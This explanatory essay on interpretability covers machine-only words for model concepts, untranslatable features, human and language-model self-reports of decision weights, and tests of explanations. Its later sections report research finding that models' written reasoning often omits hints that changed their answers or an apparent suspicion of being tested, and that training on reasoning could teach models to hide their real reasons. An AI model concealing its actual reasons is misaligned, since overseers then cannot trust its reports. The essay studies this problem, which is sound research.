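A description can also fail because no existing word fits what the network has learned. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that machines' concepts differ from people's, and that researchers should invent words for them. Its example is a unit that researchers called the "sentiment neuron" because its activation varied with how positive or negative a text was. The name leads readers to assume that the unit responds to what people call sentiment. A new word, such as "sentiment-M", would remind them that the network's concept probably differs in ways nobody has yet found.

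The paper concedes that existing words could probably describe any concept if the description could be long enough, so the claim in its title is too strong. Its better argument is that a short name is convenient because it makes a complicated idea easy to combine with others. Without the word "house", people could still describe a building in which people live, but they would find it tedious to discuss houses and couldn't form words like "houseboat". Similarly, the students found it easier to answer questions about a rule once they had recognised it as "grandparent".

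In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) taught new words to Gemma, a small Google model. A language model stores each word in its vocabulary as a list of numbers. The researchers added a list for a new word, put the word into requests such as "Give me a ___ answer", and paired the requests with examples of the kind of answer they wanted. They adjusted the new list, but none of the model's other weights, until the model tended to give such answers. Each word took 2,100 examples.

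They then asked the model what the new word meant. To test its reply, they put the reply in place of the word in new requests and measured whether the answers changed in the same way. In the table, 0% means the model's normal behaviour and 100% means the behaviour in the training examples:

| The word's intended effect | New word | Model's description of the word | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
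| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average for all seven words tested | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The average of 83% is impressive because the model had never seen a description of the words. But the descriptions weren't always equivalent to the words. For the word that produced wrong answers, one description mentioned truncated sentences and random characters, which is only one way for an answer to be wrong. The description of the word that produced "like" left out most of its effect.

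One suggested synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers was "lack". The researchers call it a machine-only synonym because "give me a lack answer" is nonsense to an English speaker but still made the models' answers shorter. Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model, the median fell from 37 sentences to 4.

This result shows a weakness in any test that uses one model to judge a description of another. "Lack" does fairly well because it has the right effect on a model, although it would tell a person almost nothing. A description that helps a simulator predict activations or a reconstructor recover them could also tell a person almost nothing. Finding out whether a description helps people requires testing it on people.

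The experiment is weaker evidence that neural networks have concepts people lack. The researchers chose most of the meanings themselves, and "short answer" is an ordinary idea. The closest to a machine's own concept was a word for answers to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability, and that too can be defined clearly in English.

### Could some features be untranslatable?

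*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) raises the stronger possibility that a language model uses distinctions for which people have no adequate concept, called "xeno-representations". If $M$ is the set of all distinctions that a model represents and uses, and $H$ is the subset that people can adequately relate to their own concepts, the xeno-representations are the distinctions in $M$ but not in $H$.

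Part of their case is mathematical. Every description is a finite string of symbols, so we could put all possible descriptions in a numbered list. If a network had infinitely many possible internal states, there would be too many sets of states to number this way, so some sets would have no description.

This is correct, but it has little bearing on trained networks. If age in the blood pressure formula can be any number in a range, most sets of ages have no finite description either, yet nobody finds the formula mysterious, because it doesn't use those sets. Anything a network computes has at least one finite description, the list of weights used to compute it. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that the argument concerns possible distinctions, not the ones a model uses. They add that a real computer has only finitely many states, so in practice the difficulty is that some descriptions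 would be far too long.

Their more useful idea is that researchers can identify an internal feature without being able to interpret it. They could find out which texts activate it, which other features it resembles, and how the model's output changes when they strengthen or suppress it, and still have no good name for it. A candidate for a xeno-representation would behave consistently in such experiments, but every attempt to label it would give a poor or unstable result.

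One of their hypothetical examples is a feature that is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes the meaning of a law, and a late step that changes the result of a computer program. "A surprise that changes the meaning of what came before" is a fair attempt at describing it, but the model might be grouping the cases by something more specific. They also imagine a scale from love to Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, where people would have no idea what lay halfway.

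All of Pierucci and colleagues' examples are invented, and their paper doesn't report finding a feature in a real model that people have no words for. They argue that researchers may have missed such features because they mostly search for concepts they already know, such as truth or refusal. That is a good reason to search differently, but it isn't evidence that such features exist. The variation that natural language autoencoders fail to recover isn't good evidence either. It might include such features, but it might also consist of noise, familiar details that didn't fit into 500 tokens, or exact quantities that are hard to put into words.

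Philosophers have had a similar debate about human languages. Davidson (1973) argued in *On the very idea of a conceptual scheme* that it makes no sense to say people might have concepts profoundly different from our own. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Davidson, Donald (1917–2003)* (1998), he identified a conceptual scheme with a set of languages that people can translate into one another. A different scheme would then be a set of languages we could not translate into ours.

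Davidson thought that if we could translate none of a supposed language, we would have no good reason to call it a language, since our evidence that somebody is saying something is that we can work out some of what they say. If we could translate most of it, we would have done so by assuming that the speakers agree with us about most things. If a sentence were still hard to translate, we couldn't tell whether they had a different concept or just a different opinion. Davidson also observed that writers who describe supposedly alien ways of thinking do so in ordinary language.

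The last point raises a problem for the example of the deceptive promise and the cadence. Researchers who have described what activates a feature, what it resembles and what it does seem to have begun translating it. If they claim that it also has a meaning they can't express, they need to explain what that meaning consists of.

But Davidson was writing about speakers, who have beliefs and make assertions that others can interpret. An internal feature doesn't assert anything, and researchers can have good evidence from measurement and intervention that it exists and matters before they know what to call it. Davidson's argument therefore doesn't show that every stable pattern in a network has an equivalent in English.

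Other philosophers reject the argument even for people. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004) claims that it rests on an equivocation, and that there could be alternative conceptual schemes even if every language can be translated. That conclusion would fit the view of Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, who think that machines have different concepts but accept that a long enough description might capture them.

The length of the description may be the more serious obstacle. A complete list of the texts that activate a feature would describe it in a sense, but nobody could read the whole list or use it to decide whether a new text belonged on it. Examples can sometimes teach people to recognize new cases better than a description can. Chess grandmasters who studied examples of AlphaZero's concepts began to find some of its moves in new positions, although nobody had named the concepts.

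## Do people and language models explain their own decisions accurately?

People usually find out why somebody made a decision by asking them, and they can ask a language model too. Lipton remarked that humans are interpretable only through the reasons they give, and that they have none of the forms of transparency researchers want from models. Nobody can work through a doctor's neurons step by step or prove what the doctor will learn from the next hundred patients, so a patient gets the doctor's own explanation of the decision instead.

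### Reasons that people give

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study they describe, researchers laid out four identical pairs of stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked about it.

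People also reported influences that had no effect. In another study, 152 students read a distressing scene from a novel, and some versions left out a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of the students who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted almost the same effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups relied on a common-sense theory about what moves readers. On this view, people explain their own decisions much as an outsider would, and they are right when the real cause happens to be plausible.

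Nisbett and Wilson admit that they mostly chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. The cause of any one person's answer is also hard to identify. For example, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, memorising the words raised the share of students who gave the expected answer from 10% to 20%. About half of the students who gave that answer would presumably have given it anyway, so a student who explained it by saying "My mother uses Tide" may have been right.

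Critics complained that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related study found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons, contrary to that study's original conclusion. The critics thought it would be more useful to ask when people can report their reasons than whether they can.

### Fitting a linear model to an expert

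A method called policy capturing, or judgment analysis, measures how much each feature affects a person's judgments. The researcher treats the person like an opaque network, shows them many cases, and fits a linear model to their answers. Suppose a doctor rates the severity of four cases from scores for pain and sleep trouble:

| Pain | Sleep trouble | Doctor's rating | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
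| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 2 | 7 | 6.75 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.25 |

The best-fitting model is 0.25 + 0.75 × pain + 0.25 × sleep trouble. Pain and sleep trouble have the same scale and spread, so pain counts three times as much. If the doctor says the two matter equally, that account doesn't match the ratings.

Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018), in *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, used the method with 28 general practitioners in Ireland. Each doctor rated 34 versions of a fictional patient with chronic back pain. The versions differed in mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain. For the typical doctor, a linear model accounted for 80% of the variation in the severity ratings, but the doctors' models differed greatly. Pain had 98% of the total importance in one doctor's model, mobility had 90% in another's, and sleep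 had 56% in a third's.

These models have the same limits as other surrogates. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021), in *Noise and SJT*, say that the models are useful even if they don't mirror the mental operations behind a judgment. For example, a linear model might closely imitate a doctor who follows if-then rules. Correlated features cause problems here too, because different measures of their importance often disagree, according to *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing*.

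Researchers also test self-knowledge by asking people how much each feature mattered and comparing the answers with the fitted coefficients. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed early studies of this kind in 1971, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, and found serious discrepancies in all of them. Nisbett and Wilson were more impressed that nearly all the studies found some agreement. They attributed this agreement to training, since a psychologist can recite the textbook rules for reading a personality test without observing their own thinking. They suggested also asking stockbrokers to estimate a neighbouring stockbroker's coefficients. If those estimates predicted a broker's own coefficients as well as the broker's self-reports did, the self-reports would not be evidence of special self-knowledge.

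*Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making* found that regression models reproduced people's judgments more accurately than models built from the importance people said they gave each feature. This isn't very surprising, because regression finds the coefficients that best fit the judgments.

### Better measurements, better self-knowledge

The early studies may have underestimated how accurately people explain their decisions. Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, point out that many of them required more than 100 judgments, which may have tired people into using simpler strategies than usual. A simple regression also can't represent a preference for a house that is neither too small nor too large. Their method needs only about a dozen choices and allows for such preferences. They found some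 evidence that people who knew their own coefficients better were happier with what they chose.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features. The researchers fitted several models to each person's choices, because many people take shortcuts such as considering only the most important feature. They then compared the best-fitting coefficients with the ones people reported:

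| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted coefficients | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used only one feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who correctly reported which shortcuts they used | 35% | 36% | 47% |

Guessing would have given about 17% in the last row. The correlations were much higher than experts expected. Morris and colleagues described the experiment with homes to 147 decision scientists, whose predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44.

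The study also included a control similar to the one Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Other participants saw all of one person's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's coefficients. Their average correlation was 0.17 lower for homes and 0.25 lower for films than that of the people who made the choices. So people knew something about their own choices that an outsider with the same evidence couldn't easily infer.

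These results are compatible with the stocking study. In the experiments with homes and films, the relevant features had labels, and the researchers had told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. Policy capturing can only detect the influence of features the researchers included. Someone could report perfectly how much size and kitchen quality mattered to them without noticing that they tend to pick whichever home is on the right. People seem to be fairly good at reporting the importance of things they deliberately considered, and poor at noticing influences that would sound absurd as reasons.

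Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who considered themselves insightful were not reliably more accurate. So a doctor's confidence in an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct.

### Asking a language model for its coefficients

Morris also worked on a parallel experiment with language models. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters who each made one kind of decision, such as Macbeth choosing a condo. Each decision depended on five features, and each feature had a random coefficient between −100 and 100.

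Suppose Macbeth's coefficients include −60 for ceiling height and 20 for floor area, and the condos score between 0 and 1 on both. A condo that scores 0.9 for ceiling height and 0.5 for floor area gets −54 + 10 = −44, while one that scores 0.2 and 0.4 gets −12 + 8 = −4. If the condos are otherwise alike, Macbeth picks the second, which has the lower ceilings.

The researchers trained the models on 50 such choices per character without showing them the coefficients. They then ran a regression on the models' new choices to estimate the coefficients the models had learned, which were close to the intended ones (correlations of 0.84 and 0.87). They asked the models how heavily they were weighting each feature in separate conversations, so the models couldn't work out the answer by looking back at their choices.

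Plunkett and colleagues also trained the models to report coefficients, using the correct answers for half of the characters, and tested them on the other half. Finally, they tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal. These were the correlations between the reported coefficients and the ones the models used:

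| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, guesses by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Instilled preferences, after training in reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Existing preferences | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Existing preferences, after training in reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The original models' guesses were almost useless, so common sense can't explain the trained models' accuracy. Even so, with a correlation of 0.54, the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the coefficients. After training in reporting, they accounted for about 55%.

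The results for existing preferences are harder to interpret. A model might use common sense both to choose Jean Valjean's cereal and to describe the choice, without any access to how it chose. The training may also have taught the models to use the answer scale better.

Plunkett and colleagues compare the trained models' scores with the correlation of about 0.80 for people, but the comparison is rough. The human figure averages a separate correlation for each person, while the models' figure combines 500 coefficients from 100 kinds of decision. Also, about half of the people choosing homes used a single feature, which is easy to report.

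### Accurate reports without introspection

An accurate report doesn't prove that a model examined its own workings. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that for a report to count as introspection in a strong sense, it must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could recover from the input alone, and it must come from a representation of those states. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations get unusually large would detect tampering, but it wouldn't be introspecting in this sense.

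Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one kind, models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. They found that a simple classifier given only the input words predicted these labels about as well as the models did, or better.

In the other kind of study, researchers altered a model's activations to "inject" a concept and asked whether the model noticed anything. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes noticed. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they left the activations alone but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with the concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often described this as an injection too. When the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models still couldn't tell the cases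 apart. They may have detected only that something was odd. Singh and colleagues couldn't test the original Claude model because nobody outside Anthropic has access to it.

They consider the experiment with hidden preferences the most carefully controlled positive result so far, though they didn't repeat it. But they note that training may have taught the model a fact such as "Macbeth dislikes high ceilings" as well as the habit of choosing low ones. The model would then be recalling the fact, much as Nisbett and Wilson thought stockbrokers were recalling their training. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this is possible.

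A correct stored fact about a model's preferences is as useful as introspection for predicting its next choice. The difference could matter if later training changed the preferences but not the stored fact, because the model would then confidently report preferences it no longer had. Even an accurate report of a lasting preference may leave out what caused a particular decision.

A researcher who can collect thousands of a model's choices doesn't need its self-reports, because regression will recover the coefficients more reliably. Self-reports would be most useful when nobody knows which features to vary, because they might include one that the researchers hadn't considered and could then test.

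### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Most explanations are sentences and have no coefficients to check. Researchers can instead test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do in other cases, a property called counterfactual simulatability.

Suppose a language model rejects a loan application and says it did so because the applicant's income is below £20,000. Readers predict its decisions on ten altered versions of the application, and researchers then run the model on all ten to check the predictions. If readers get six right without the explanation and eight right with it, the explanation helped them predict two more decisions correctly. An explanation like "I considered all the circumstances" probably wouldn't improve their predictions.

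Whether an explanation passes a test on altered cases depends on what is altered. Suppose a model explains its decision by the applicant's income but really used the postcode. If people with low incomes mostly live in certain postcodes, the explanation could still help predict the model's decisions on most realistic applications. Changing only the postcode would show that the explanation is wrong. A good test therefore needs cases in which the stated reason and other likely reasons lead to different predictions.

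Human readers are slow and expensive, so researchers often use language models to make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, found that these models can make the predictions largely without using the explanation. They tested explanations of programs that classify text, for example by identifying a person's occupation from a biography. The programs had misclassified half of the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the true answer would score 50%. Language models given only a description of the task and the names of the classes scored above 70% on several datasets, which required giving the same wrong answer as the program in at least 40% of the cases it misclassified.

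Three kinds of explanation, including written reasons, improved these scores only slightly. In one set of biographies, a method that linked "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth" did no better than one that listed "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". The predictors seem to have mostly solved the classification task themselves. Explicitly telling them to imitate the program generally made them less accurate at imitating it.

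Researchers can make this harder by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", but then an explanation can score well just by revealing what the labels stand for. When Poché and colleagues gave only the class's real name as an "explanation", it scored higher than every genuine method they compared it with.

The same shortcut could affect tests of how well language models explain their own decisions, though the study didn't include any. A predictor that has learned that penguins can't fly can guess another model's answer about penguins without an explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend including more cases that the model gets wrong, because general knowledge helps less with those.

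### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This may avoid the problem of explanations invented afterwards if the answer depends on the written steps, as it sometimes does. For example, if a model multiplies 17 by 24 by writing 340 + 68 = 408, a researcher can change the 68 to 78 and see whether the answer becomes 418. If it does, the model was using that step.

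The reasoning can still leave out something that affected the answer. Suppose a model answers B to an exam question, but switches to C when somebody adds a note suggesting C. The note evidently changed the answer, so reasoning that supports C without mentioning the note is incomplete at best. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models with such hints. Among the answers that a hint had changed, often fewer than 20% came with written reasoning that acknowledged the hint.

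Plunkett and colleagues point out that such studies measure what models mention unprompted, whereas their own experiment measures what models can report when asked. A model might be able to report an influence that it doesn't mention unprompted. But people who chose the stockings on the right still denied that position had affected their choice when asked directly, so asking may not always help.

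Anthropic's translations of Claude's activations into text suggest a similar gap. They sometimes showed signs that Claude suspected it was being tested when its written reasoning didn't mention a test. If the translations are accurate, the reasoning left out something that might have affected what Claude did.

Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks honest could teach it to hide its real reasons. According to Plunkett and colleagues, many researchers therefore consider it unsafe to train the most advanced models directly on their written reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues suggest instead training models to describe their decisions accurately in settings where researchers can check the descriptions. They hope this would also make the written reasoning more accurate, but they haven't yet tested whether it does.

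### Do people hold machines to a stricter standard?

Patients routinely accept a few sentences of explanation from doctors, whose brains nobody can inspect. A hospital that employs these doctors but rejects a more accurate neural network because nobody can read its weights seems to be applying a double standard. Lipton warned that some arguments against black boxes would rule out any model that could match people on complex tasks. He also worried that doctors' demands for transparency might sometimes reflect institutional bias against new methods.

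There are good reasons to treat people and models differently, though. Patients rely on a doctor's qualifications, colleagues and professional record as well as on what the doctor says. People can often predict one another because they share much background knowledge, while a network may fail in ways that nobody expects. The 28 Irish doctors had 28 different ways of judging back pain, so one doctor's quirk would affect only that doctor's patients, whereas a quirk in a model used by every hospital would affect patients everywhere.

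Models are also much easier to test than people. Researchers can run a model on any number of cases, change one feature at a time, and record every activation. Few doctors would agree to judge 5,000 altered cases, and those who did would get tired and remember earlier answers. It seems reasonable to ask for this kind of evidence from models, even though it is almost impossible to collect from people.

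Human explanations may be a poor standard. Lipton mentions evidence that attributing selection decisions to virtues such as "leadership" or "originality" often disguises racial or gender discrimination. A model trained to give explanations that people find satisfying could learn to disguise discrimination in the same way, on a much larger scale. A university could fit a linear model to its admissions officers' decisions to check whether their stated reasons accounted for the differences in outcome between applicants. It would have to interpret the coefficients carefully, since a non-zero coefficient for race could have several causes, but it would learn more than it could from the officers' explanations alone.
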